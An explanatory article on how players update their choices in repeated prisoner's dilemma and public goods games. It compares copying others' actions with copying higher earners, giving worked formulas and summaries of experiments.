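# Updating on Others' Actions or on Payoffs in Repeated Group Games

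## Repeated group games and what players can see

In game theory, a group game has several players who each make a choice, and everyone's earnings depend on all the choices. The game is repeated when people play it round after round and can adjust to what happened earlier. Economists, psychologists and biologists use such games mainly to study cooperation, which here means giving up some of one's own earnings so that others benefit. In laboratory experiments, people usually cooperate a good deal at first and then less and less, and researchers have argued for decades about why.

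An update rule determines how a player uses what they observed in past rounds to make their next choice. Players with an action-based rule respond to what others did, as in conditional cooperation, where people give more after others have given more. Players with a payoff-difference rule compare their own earnings with someone else's and tend to copy the higher earner. Players with an own-payoff rule consider only their own past choices and the earnings from those choices. Theoretical models of cooperation have mostly assumed that players copy whoever earned more, but people can often see what others do without learning what they earn. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) suspect that this mismatch helps explain why so many of the models' predictions fail in the laboratory.

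### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest game of this kind has two players. In the usual story, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers the same deal to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both keep silent, they serve token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both confess.

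Each player either cooperates (keeps silent) or defects (confesses), and four payoffs define the game: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, used T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, defecting always earns more than cooperating, 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore earn 1 each, although they would have earned 5 each by cooperating.

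The prisoner's dilemma was studied as a repeated game from the start. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides the result equally among all members, including those who put in nothing.

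Laboratories have settled on a fairly standard version with four players, an endowment of 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, ran it with 616 participants in Lausanne. Each unit in the account becomes 1.6 units, of which every member gets a quarter, so a contributor gets back 0.4 for each unit given. This number is the marginal return. If cᵢ stands for the contribution of player i, then

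payoff of player i = 20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

Giving one more unit lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6, whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by 0.6. The game is a dilemma because the marginal return is below 1 but exceeds 1 when multiplied by the number of players. If all four players give everything, each earns 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. A single free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and a single full contributor among three free riders earns 8. From highest to lowest, these four payoffs correspond to T, R, P and S.

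Suppose the four players contribute 20, 15, 10 and 5 in one round. The total is 50, so each player receives 0.4 × 50 = 20 from the multiplied account.

| Contribution | Kept | Share of the account | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Whoever gave 5 less earned exactly 5 more, and this holds in general. Take any two members i and j of the same group and subtract one payoff from the other. The endowment and the share of the account are the same for both and cancel, which leaves

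payoff of i − payoff of j = −(cᵢ − cⱼ).

The difference in payoffs between two group members is the difference in their contributions with the sign reversed. The marginal return cancels out, so this holds however productive the account is. Within a group, the top earner is therefore always the lowest contributor, and a player who copies the top earner makes the same choices as one who copies the lowest contributor regardless of earnings. Because choices alone cannot distinguish these two players, an experimenter has to vary what they see or use a game where payoffs and contributions are not related in this way.

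### Actions, strategies and update rules

An action is what a player does in one round, such as contributing 10. A strategy for a repeated game is a complete plan that specifies an action for every possible history of play. One strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. John Nash described it in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, and observed that it can be an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. If players know which round is the last, they have no selfish reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Burton-Chellew and Guérin told their participants that the game would last nine rounds, so by this reasoning selfish and fully rational players who expect one another to be the same would contribute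 nothing in any round.

Real participants do contribute, but they contribute less as the rounds go by. Neither of Nash's cases describes this pattern, and an update rule is an attempt to do so. Such a rule usually draws on the last round or two and is not guaranteed to produce an optimal result. An update rule that assigns a choice to every history is also a strategy, but a restricted one, since it can use only what the player saw.

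The vocabulary differs between fields, which causes some confusion. In evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population, "strategy" often means only cooperating or defecting. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) uses the word this way. In its model, one randomly chosen player may change strategy at each step, and strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread. Under the Fermi rule, a common rule of this type, a player copies another with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in their earnings. Other models let all players revise at once, which is closer to a laboratory round. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) stress that when players interact only with neighbours on a network, the predicted course of play depends crucially on the rule they use to change their behaviour.

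### Four kinds of information

After a round, an experimenter can show a player four things: the player's own action, the player's own payoff, the others' actions and the others' payoffs. The data set behind *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (2017), a meta-study of 89 sets of experiments, divides feedback similarly, into information about one's own or others' earnings, others' choices, or some combination. Players normally remember their own action, so experimenters manipulate the other three.

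| Kind of rule | Own action | Own payoff | Others' actions | Others' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | In some versions | No | Yes | No |
| Payoff-difference | To keep it if not copying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own-payoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A payoff-difference rule requires the most information, since a player must know who earned more and what that person did. An own-payoff rule requires so little that its users need not even know they are playing a game, as Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2017) note in *Learning in Network Games*.

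The table leaves out knowledge of the rules. Some action-based players need it. Consider a player who looks at what the others did last time and picks the action that would have earned most against it, which economists call a myopic best response. This requires the payoff formula, although it requires no sight of anybody's actual earnings. (In the standard public goods game the exercise is rather dull, because the answer is always to contribute nothing.)

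Experiments also differ in how much detail players see about others' actions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some groups each member's contribution and other groups only the average. They also varied whether players saw their own earnings, so some participants saw only contributions, some only their own earnings, some both and some neither. No participant saw a groupmate's earnings.

### When players can work out earnings they do not see

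Players can sometimes work out a number that is hidden from them. In the standard game, a player who knows the formula and sees all four contributions can calculate all four payoffs. Players can also work out contributions from payoffs. For example, someone who gave 10 and earned 30, and who sees that a groupmate earned 35, can use the identity to work out that the groupmate gave 5.

With less to go on, players can recover less. A player who gave 10 and earned 30, and sees nothing else, can still find what the other three gave in total:

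(30 − 20 + 0.6 × 10) / 0.4 = 40.

But the 40 could be made up of contributions of 20, 15 and 5, or of 14, 13 and 13. The player can work out that the others earned about 26.7 on average, but not who earned most or what that person contributed. Players can therefore calculate the group average from their own payoff, but not the individual contributions. Either form of information about contributions is enough for players to calculate their own payoff, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the payoff information "technically redundant" for anyone who already sees contributions and fully understands the game.

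That last condition is important. When asked whether the contribution that maximises earnings in a single round depends on what the others give, only a quarter of participants correctly answered no. The other three quarters probably were not working out their groupmates' payoffs between rounds.

*Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment* gives more direct evidence that showing players a number affects them differently from letting them compute it. Nikiforakis added a punishment stage to the standard game, in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Before that stage, some groups saw each member's contribution and others saw each member's payoff. All players also knew the group total, so they could work out the same facts in either treatment. Contributions held steady at about half the endowment when players saw contributions, but declined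 when they saw payoffs. With six groups per treatment, the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level and only after the fifth round, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Redundant information does not always lower cooperation, however. In *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024) had 96 students in Wuhan play the standard public goods game for 20 rounds. Everyone saw their own contribution, the group total and their own profit. Half also saw what they had kept, what the other three had given in total and a record of all past rounds. Average contributions were 14.70 percent of the endowment without the extra display and 20.47 percent with it. The difference narrowly missed significance at the usual 5 percent level (p is about 0.06, and one of the two tests was one-tailed). Liu, Tsai and colleagues think the fuller display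 encouraged people to contribute as a signal to the others. The record of past rounds is redundant only for players who remember every round, so it may have given some players new information.

On a network, by contrast, players may have no information about others' earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts placed 16 people on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so that everyone had four neighbours. Each person chose one action per round, played it against all four neighbours and earned the sum of the four games. Everyone saw their neighbours' actions, but they saw their neighbours' earnings in only one of the two treatments.

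Suppose you cooperated and see that one neighbour also cooperated and another defected. The cooperating neighbour got 5 from you and either 0 or 5 from each of three people you cannot see, for a total of 5 to 20. The defecting neighbour got 6 from you and either 1 or 6 from each of three others, for a total of 9 to 24. Either of them may have earned more. You can work out your own earnings, since they depend only on actions you see, but you cannot work out your neighbours'. The public goods identity has no counterpart here either, since a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 20, while a defector who met only one cooperator earns 9.

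Kovářík and colleagues argue that a player in a pair can work out the opponent's payoff from their two actions, but generally cannot do so on a network. They add that players cannot copy successful others if nobody sees others' payoffs. This is true for most networks, but not for a single group with visible contributions, where a player can calculate everyone's payoffs and copy the top earner.

Players see even less of what determines their payoffs in public goods games on networks. In the version that *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) describes, each player hosts a game with all their neighbours and also joins the game that each neighbour hosts. On a large square grid, each player plays in five games. The neighbours' games include eight people two steps away, whose contributions also affect the player's earnings. Players therefore can't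 work out even their own payoffs from their neighbours' actions alone, so an experimenter who hides those payoffs deprives them of information.

Kovářík and colleagues let participants in eight-person networks buy information between rounds, at a small price for each item. Depending on the treatment, around 40 to 50 percent asked for their neighbours' past actions and around 30 to 50 percent for their own payoffs. They asked for their neighbours' payoffs only 8 to 12 percent of the time. When information was free, participants requested nearly all of it nearly every time, so they had some interest in their neighbours' payoffs but were rarely willing to pay to see them. The game also gave them little reason to imitate, because it rewarded neighbours for choosing different actions. A player could earn 70 with action B against a neighbour's A, but if that neighbour then copied B, both would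 get 10. In a prisoner's dilemma, where copying a successful defector does not backfire so quickly, people might take more interest in what their neighbours earn.

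## The case for updating on others' actions

Outside the laboratory, people usually can't see what their neighbours earned. A worker sees which colleagues stay late to finish a shared project, but not what each of them gains from it. Zheng and colleagues object to payoff-difference rules on these grounds, because such rules require players to share their payoffs as well as their choices, an assumption they call "often neither feasible nor realistic". Sánchez (2018) had already pointed out in *Physics of human cooperation* that we know whether people cooperated with us, but generally don't know how much they gained from it.

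### The argument from private earnings

The argument is that people mostly see what others do but not what they earn, and that nobody can follow a rule that needs information they lack. Where both premises hold, people cannot be copying whoever earned more. But this excludes only payoff-difference rules. A player who can't see others' earnings might respond to their actions, or might ignore everyone else and learn from her own earnings. Zheng and colleagues go on to recommend reinforcement learning, in which players come to favour the choices that have paid off for them. They also criticise most such models of public goods games for letting players consider only their own past actions, when real people watch their neighbours too.

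Anyone who holds the action-based view therefore needs evidence that people respond to what others do. Zheng and colleagues rely mainly on *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014), which re-analysed three experiments where people played with their neighbours on a grid. Players copied their best-earning neighbour no more often than chance would produce, but the neighbours' actions helped predict what players did next. Zheng and colleagues also cite the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, in which, by their account, imitation explains about 62 percent of choices, and Sánchez on the general gap between models and experiments.

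These works are less independent than they look. Traulsen and colleagues' experiment is one of the three in the re-analysis, and Sánchez, who co-authored the re-analysis, relies on it for his claim that people disregard their neighbours' earnings. The 62 percent figure, if anything, supports updating on payoffs, although Grujić and colleagues point out that with only two actions, a player will often match the top earner by accident.

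A bigger difficulty is that players in all three experiments saw their neighbours' earnings after every round, so the results can't show what people do when earnings are private. They are evidence about a stronger claim, that people disregard others' earnings even when they see them. Grujić and Lenaerts, however, found that their participants did imitate more successful neighbours when they could see the payoffs. If that result holds up, the stronger claim is false, but the argument from private earnings is unaffected, because it concerns only people who lack the information.

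Sánchez also cites as evidence experiments in which people can drop partners and find new ones. Participants seem to choose partners by their past actions rather than their earnings. He limits the argument to humans. Bacteria that do well leave more offspring, so their behaviour spreads without any of them observing the others, and a model in which higher earners multiply may describe them correctly.

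### Matching and copying

The simplest action-based rule for a public goods game is to contribute a fixed fraction k of what the group gave on average in the last round:

next contribution = k × last round's average.

A player with k = 1 matches the average, and a player with k = 0.9 gives slightly less. In a group that contributed 20, 15, 10 and 5, the average is 12.5, so a player with k = 0.9 would give 11.25 next. This is a form of conditional cooperation, which Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr identified in public goods experiments in 2001. Players could follow the rule without seeing individual contributions, since they can work out the average from their own earnings.

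Players can also copy one another without looking at earnings. Sánchez's two examples are copying the majority and cooperating with a probability proportional to the number of neighbours who cooperated. Let c be the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. A player who copies the majority cooperates if c is above one half and defects if it is below. The simplest case of the second example is copying one neighbour at random. The player then cooperates with probability c, since that is the chance of picking a neighbour who cooperated.

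The two rules treat minority actions differently. If a quarter of the neighbours cooperated, a player who copies the majority will always defect, while a player who copies a random neighbour will cooperate a quarter of the time.

Random copying also works with contributions of any size. In the group above, the player who gave 20 would next give 15, 10 or 5 with equal probability. On average, that player would give 10, which is the mean of the other three contributions. Random copying thus resembles matching the others' average, but players can only copy amounts that somebody has already given, so contributions stop changing once everyone gives the same amount.

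### Moody conditional cooperation

The rules so far take no account of what the player did last time. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), added this after watching 169 people play on a grid in Madrid, where each had eight neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, write the rule as two straight lines:

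probability of cooperating after having cooperated = d + γc

probability of cooperating after having defected = a + βc

They take d = 0.38, γ = 0.62, a = 0.15 and β = −0.1 from the Madrid experiment. A player who has just cooperated will certainly cooperate again if all the neighbours cooperated, and will do so with probability 0.38 if none did. A player who has just defected is unlikely to cooperate, and the probability falls from 0.15 to 0.05 as the number of cooperating neighbours rises from none to all. With these values, players are conditional cooperators only after they have cooperated themselves, which is why the rule has "moody" in its name.

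The moody rule includes some simpler rules as special cases. If d = a and γ = β, the player's own last action makes no difference, and the rule reduces to plain conditional cooperation. If also d = 0 and γ = 1, the probability of cooperating is c in both lines, which is random copying. The next table compares the probability of cooperating under each rule, using the Madrid values for the moody rule.

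| Rule | Two of eight neighbours cooperated | Six of eight cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the majority | 0 | 1 |
| Copy a random neighbour | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Moody, after cooperating | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Moody, after defecting | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues describe most of the Madrid players as moody, but some defected more than 80 percent of the time and a few cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. They included all three types in their simulations and found the same level of cooperation on every kind of network they tried.

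The rule also suits games with two actions better than games with many. Using a separate line for each possible last contribution from 0 to 20 would require 42 parameters instead of four. Grujić and colleagues concede that rules resembling the Fermi rule might be more applicable in games with many actions. This concession matters because the standard public goods game is one of them.

### Best response to observed play

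Myopic best response, which picks the action that would have earned the most in the last round, is also an action-based rule. In the prisoner's dilemma on a network, if a fraction c of a player's neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns an average of Rc + S(1 − c) per neighbour and defecting earns Tc + P(1 − c). With T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, these come to 5c and 5c + 1, so the player looks at the neighbours' actions every round but always defects.

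Best response ignores the neighbours' payoffs, as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues note, so the argument that earnings are private does not count against it. However, at least some people in these experiments keep cooperating for dozens of rounds, which is evidence against best response.

Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, study a gentler version with memory. After a round, the player gives every available action a score, based on what it would have earned against the actions the others took:

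new score = (1 − λ) × old score + what the action would have earned.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the player forgets. The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × score), so higher-scoring actions are more likely but not certain. A larger η makes the player more sensitive to differences in score. Bladon and Galla call this reinforcement learning, but their players also score actions they did not take, which requires observing the others and knowing the payoff formula. The rule is therefore action-based in the sense used here.

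Suppose players in the standard public goods game can give either 20 or nothing. Giving 20 always costs the giver 12, since each unit given returns only 0.4. If only the last round counts (λ = 1) and η = 0.1, the player gives 20 with probability 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 0.23. This probability is the same whether the other players all contribute fully or all free ride. The softer rule therefore allows some cooperation to persist but cannot produce conditional cooperation, at least in a game where the cost of giving never varies.

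Observing others matters more when the best action depends on what they do. Bladon and Galla give players the option of staying out of the game for a small guaranteed payoff. A player then does best to free ride if the others contribute, to stay out if they free ride, and to contribute if they stay out. When players forget slowly enough, their choices cycle.

### When players can infer earnings from actions

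The first premise of the argument fails in a single public goods group with visible contributions, because players can work out everyone's earnings from the contributions. Even without doing the arithmetic, they can tell who earned the most if they realise that it is always the lowest contributor.

An experiment by Nikiforakis suggests that many people who see others' contributions don't convert them into payoffs and respond to those. If they did, seeing contributions should have had the same effect as seeing payoffs, but contributions declined in groups that saw payoffs and not in groups that saw contributions. First-round contributions, which players made before any feedback, did not differ significantly between the treatments. Nikiforakis (2010), *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, reports significantly less cooperation when people see their peers' earnings,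 although the incentives are identical.

Players used the feedback to decide how much to give next and, in the punishment stage, whom to punish. They punished less often when they saw payoffs, so part of the fall in contributions may be due to the reduced threat of punishment. If so, the fall is weaker evidence of how players revise their contributions.

The argument from private earnings is strongest for networks and overlapping groups, where players usually can't infer their neighbours' earnings. For a single group with visible contributions, the argument depends on evidence that people don't infer each other's earnings, and that evidence is fairly limited.

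### Whether the response to others depends on the stakes

None of the payoffs T, R, P and S appears in the moody formula. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs enter their model only through the parameters and the mix of player types, and that they have no way to connect payoffs to either. This would matter little if people responded to others in the same way whatever the payoffs were.

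Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, found that they do not. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. In the study, 106 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, completed eight such games with different payoffs, and another 32 dropped out. In each game, they chose a move as first player and a response, as second player, to cooperation and to defection. Nobody learned any results until the end, when one randomly drawn game determined the payment, so participants could not update on anyone's actions or earnings between games.

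A conditional cooperator in this design responds to cooperation by cooperating and to defection by defecting. The table gives the share of participants who chose this strategy in each game. R was always 500. The threshold in the fourth column comes from a model discussed below.

| T | S | P | Threshold | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 400 | 0.18 | 48.1% |
| 600 | 180 | 400 | 0.24 | 44.3% |
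| 600 | 20 | 200 | 0.17 | 42.5% |
| 800 | 20 | 200 | 0.38 | 38.7% |
| 600 | 90 | 200 | 0.20 | 35.8% |
| 800 | 40 | 400 | 0.39 | 34.9% |
| 800 | 90 | 200 | 0.42 | 33.0% |
| 800 | 180 | 400 | 0.48 | 27.4% |

Raising T from 600 to 800, which makes exploiting a cooperator more profitable, lowered conditional cooperation by 9.2 percentage points on average. Lowering S, which hurts an exploited first mover more, raised conditional cooperation by 5.9 points. When Gächter and colleagues tested the games in pairs, only the effect of T in the games with P = 400 was significant. Both effects were significant in a regression on all 848 decisions.

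Only 26 percent of participants used the same second-mover strategy in all eight games. Half of these always free rode and half always cooperated conditionally. The other 74 percent switched at least once, but the payoffs don't explain all of this switching, because people also switch when the payoffs stay the same. Gächter and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people played the same public goods game five times, and only 37 percent kept to one strategy throughout. Better evidence that payoffs matter is that the switching had a direction.

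One explanation is that people dislike being ahead of others, as in a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Suppose a second mover loses w units of satisfaction for every unit by which she out-earns the first mover. If the first mover has cooperated, cooperating in return is worth R, and defecting is worth T − w(T − S). She therefore cooperates if

w > (T − R) / (T − S).

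This is the threshold in the table. A higher T raises it and a lower S reduces it, so someone with w = 0.3 would cooperate conditionally in all four games with T = 600 and free ride in all four with T = 800. This fits the data only partly. Conditional cooperation falls steadily as the threshold rises among the games with T = 800, but not among those with T = 600.

*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2024), a later working paper on the same experiment, notes that the pattern also fits models of stochastic choice, in which people choose with some randomness. A selfish second mover might make mistakes, but fewer when they cost her more. A higher T makes her less likely to return cooperation by mistake, so she looks like a conditional cooperator less often. A lower S makes her less likely to cooperate by mistake after a defection, so she looks like one more often.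 Both effects match what Gächter and colleagues observed. In the journal version, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) favor the social preferences explanation and call conditional cooperation "not a fixed trait".

Other evidence on the stakes is mixed. A review by Thöni and Volk of 17 public goods experiments found similar proportions of conditional cooperators across different marginal returns and group sizes. That is compatible with many individuals switching, if the switches roughly cancel out. In the grid experiments, Grujić and colleagues noticed that players surrounded by defectors cooperated much less in the one experiment where cooperating then lowered their payoff. But that experiment's instructions also described the actions as cooperative or non-cooperative, while the other two experiments used colours, so the payoffs may not fully explain the difference.

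The second movers' sensitivity to the stakes does not support payoff-difference rules, because they knew the payoff table and responded to an action without seeing what anyone had earned. It does limit how well a fitted action-based rule can be applied to other games. In Madrid, T was 10, R was 7, and both P and S were 0, so a player lost nothing by cooperating with a defector. There is no good reason to expect the same d, γ, a and β in a game where cooperating with a defector costs money.

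## The case for copying those who earn more

In theory, payoff-difference rules should carry over to new games more easily than fitted action-based rules. Payoff-difference rules use earnings directly, so a theorist can change T or the marginal return and get a new prediction without running another experiment.

Copying those who earn more also requires little understanding of the game. A player who does it needn't know the payoff formula or predict what the others will do next. If everyone behaves this way, high-earning actions spread and low-earning ones die out, much as under natural selection, so economists and biologists can use the same mathematics. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) adds a psychological reason: people need acceptance from those around them, so they probably have a strong drive to imitate better-off peers.

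### Imitate-the-best

A player who follows imitate-the-best copies the action of her highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than she did. Otherwise she keeps her own. Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*, call this "unconditional imitation", because the size of the difference in earnings doesn't matter.

In the group that contributed 20, 15, 10 and 5 and earned 20, 25, 30 and 35, the other three players might all copy the one who gave 5. Everyone would then give 5 in the next round and earn 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 23. Only the player who had given 20 would earn more than before, and the player they copied would fall from 35 to 23. Copying the top earner would not reproduce the payoff of 35, because that payoff depended on the other players giving more than 5.

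Even a player who switches alone gains less than the comparison suggests. If the player who gave 20 had given 5 and the others had given the same amounts, she would have earned 29, which is 9 more than she got, whereas the gap between her and the top earner was 15.

### Proportional imitation

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, worked out how people should learn from others if they know almost nothing. In his model, people repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. Between rounds, each person sees one other person's action and payoff, and forgets all earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the population's expected payoff, whatever payoffs the actions yield. He proved that people who follow such a rule either keep their own action or copy the one they observed, since any third action might be the worst available.

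The rule he recommends is proportional imitation. A player never copies someone who earned less, and copies someone who earned more with probability

(other's payoff − own payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

Payoffs in the standard public goods game run from 8 to 44, a range of 36. A player who earned 20 and sees someone who earned 35 would therefore copy that person with probability 15/36, or about 0.42.

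It may be reasonable to copy a higher earner less than half the time, because a single payoff may be due to luck and always copying whoever did better can go wrong. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The risky action is better, since it pays 4 on average. But when a safe player and a risky player compare results, the safe player has done better 60 percent of the time. If people always copy the better result, more of them switch from risky to safe than the other way, and a large population ends up with the worse action.

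Proportional imitation corrects this by giving more weight to large payoff differences. The range is now 10, so a safe player who observes a risky one switches with probability 0.4 × 7/10 = 0.28. A risky player who observes a safe one switches with probability 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18. The gap between these probabilities, 0.10, equals the difference in average payoffs, 4 − 3, divided by the range.

Schlag's argument depends on people knowing little. He points out that someone who knew the expected payoffs of both actions should always copy the better one, and that someone who knew the whole situation should play a best response. Experimenters normally explain the payoffs of a public goods game, so the argument doesn't show that their participants ought to imitate, although it may partly apply to the many who misunderstand the game. It doesn't justify imitate-the-best either. Schlag (1999), in *Which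 One Should I Imitate?*, found that people who observe two others should sometimes copy the second most successful person in the sample.

### The replicator equation

Much of the appeal of payoff-difference rules comes from their link to the replicator equation, the central equation of evolutionary game theory. Let p be the share of the population that uses some action. The equation is

rate of change of p = p × (average payoff of the action − average payoff in the population).

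Under the replicator equation, an action that earns more than the population average becomes more common, and the further above average it is, the faster it grows. Schlag proved that the shares approximately follow this equation in the short run, with the payoff difference divided by the payoff range, if everyone in a large population follows proportional imitation and observes others at random. If the payoff range is 10, and half the population plays safe and earns 3 while the other half plays risky and earns 4 on average, the population average is 3.5. The share of risky players then rises by 0.5 × (4 − 3.5)/10 = 0.025 in one round, from 50 to 52.5 percent.

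Fontanari gives a shorter proof, in which people compare the results of a single round. Luck cancels out because the probability of copying rises linearly with the gap in earnings, and the average gap equals the gap between average earnings. This linearity matters more than the ban on copying lower earners. In the 2025 model in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, people copy someone with equal earnings half the time, and the probability rises or falls linearly as the other person earns more or less. They sometimes copy people who did worse, but a large population still follows the replicator equation.

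For cooperation, the equation makes a bleak prediction. Let c be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random, again with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators on average, so cooperators fall short of the population average by 1 − c. This gives

rate of change of c = −c(1 − c),

which is negative unless everyone already cooperates or nobody does. Theorists who wanted to explain cooperation with these rules therefore had to add something, such as a network on which cooperators can form clusters.

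### The Fermi rule

A player who follows the Fermi rule picks one other person at random, usually a neighbour, and copies that person's action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(other's payoff − own payoff) / K)).

K is the noise level. With a payoff gap of 15 and K = 10, the exponent is −1.5, and the lower earner copies the higher earner with probability 1 / (1 + 0.22), or 0.82. If the higher earner makes the comparison instead, she copies the lower earner with probability 0.18. With K = 1, the lower earner almost certainly copies. With K = 100, the probability is 0.54, only slightly above chance.

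The Fermi rule's single parameter thus covers everything from always copying a higher earner to copying at random, which may be why the rule has lasted. *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (2026), which uses the rule in a model of overlapping groups, describes it as widely used and attributes the occasional copying of lower earners to bounded rationality. The rule also needs less information than imitate-the-best. As Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues note, a player needs to know only one neighbour's earnings, even when the noise is so low that she always copies a higher earner.

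But the curve is not a straight line, so the Fermi rule doesn't lead exactly to the replicator equation, as Fontanari shows. How much this matters depends on the noise. In the example with the safe and risky actions, with K = 10, a safe player has a 0.52 chance of copying a risky one and a risky player has a 0.48 chance of copying a safe one, so the better action spreads. With K = 1, the chances are 0.43 and 0.57, and the worse action spreads.

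The noise also weakens the claim that payoff-difference rules carry over from game to game. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing K by ten, so a theorist needs a value of K for each new game. If that value comes from fitting data, the Fermi rule has much the same difficulty as the moody rule.

### Whom to copy

Economists found that the choice of whom a player compares herself with can matter more than the formula she uses. They showed this for Cournot markets, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, Vega Redondo (1996) assumed that firms copy the most successful firm in their own market and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all produce the competitive, or Walrasian, output, which maximises a firm's profit if it takes the price as given. In Schlag's model,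 people instead observe others who have the same role but play against different opponents. In a Cournot market, this leads to the Nash equilibrium, where output is lower and profits are higher.

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, trace the disagreement to differences in whom the firms observe. In their example, three firms have no costs and sell at a price of 120 minus total output. The firms maximise their joint profit when they produce 20 each and earn 1,200 apiece. In the Nash equilibrium they produce 30 each and earn 900. At the competitive output of 40 each, the price is zero and the firms earn nothing.

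Now suppose there are several such markets, all doing the same thing, and one firm in one market changes its output.

| All firms produce | One firm switches to | Its profit | Its rivals' profit | Profit of firms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 800 | 600 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

The firm that raises its output from 30 to 40 loses 100, but each of its rivals loses 300. Rivals who look only at their own market see that it earned the most, so they copy it and the market moves to the competitive outcome. A firm in another market still earns 900, more than the 800 this firm now earns, so it has no reason to copy. In the second row, the firm that cuts its output gains 300 but earns less than its rivals. They don't copy it, but firms in other markets, which are earning nothing, do. Firms therefore stay at the competitive output if they compare themselves with their rivals,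 and at the Nash output if they compare themselves with firms in the same position in other markets.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega Redondo's result to other games in which a move can hurt the mover but hurt the opponents more. One of them is the common-pool resource game, where people divide their effort between a shared resource, such as a fishery, and an outside activity. If they copy the most successful member of their own group, they eventually exploit the resource until it returns no more than the outside activity. A single experiment by one player is enough to start the shift towards this outcome but not to undo it.

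However, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that Vega Redondo's result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, because every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount then recurs in the long run. The competitive outcome still predicted behavior in their laboratory markets well.

In the standard public goods game, a player who stops giving while her three groupmates still give everything earns 44, more than the 24 her groupmates earn and the 32 earned by members of fully cooperative groups. Within a group, the top earner always gave least, so copying that person can never raise contributions. But copying someone in another group can raise them. A member of a group where nobody gives earns 20, and if she sees someone in a fully cooperative group earning 32, she will copy that person's contribution of 20.

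She will then earn 8, because her own groupmates still give nothing. This mistake is less likely in Schlag's model, where people in the same role draw their opponents at random from the same pool, so one person's payoff is a fair guide to what another could earn. It may be a poor guide in groups with fixed members.

Networks fall between the two theories. Grujić and Lenaerts treat Vega Redondo's rule as equivalent to imitate-the-best on a network, because players copy the neighbours they play against. But those neighbours also play against people the player never meets, so their earnings depend only partly on the player's own action.

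### Signs of success

None of this answers the objection that people seldom know what others earn. Defenders of payoff-difference rules can reply that people don't need exact figures. A farmer can see her neighbour's new barn without reading the accounts, and a shopkeeper can see which competitors expand and which close. Profitable practices can even become more common without anyone comparing earnings or copying others, if profitable firms open new branches and unprofitable ones shut.

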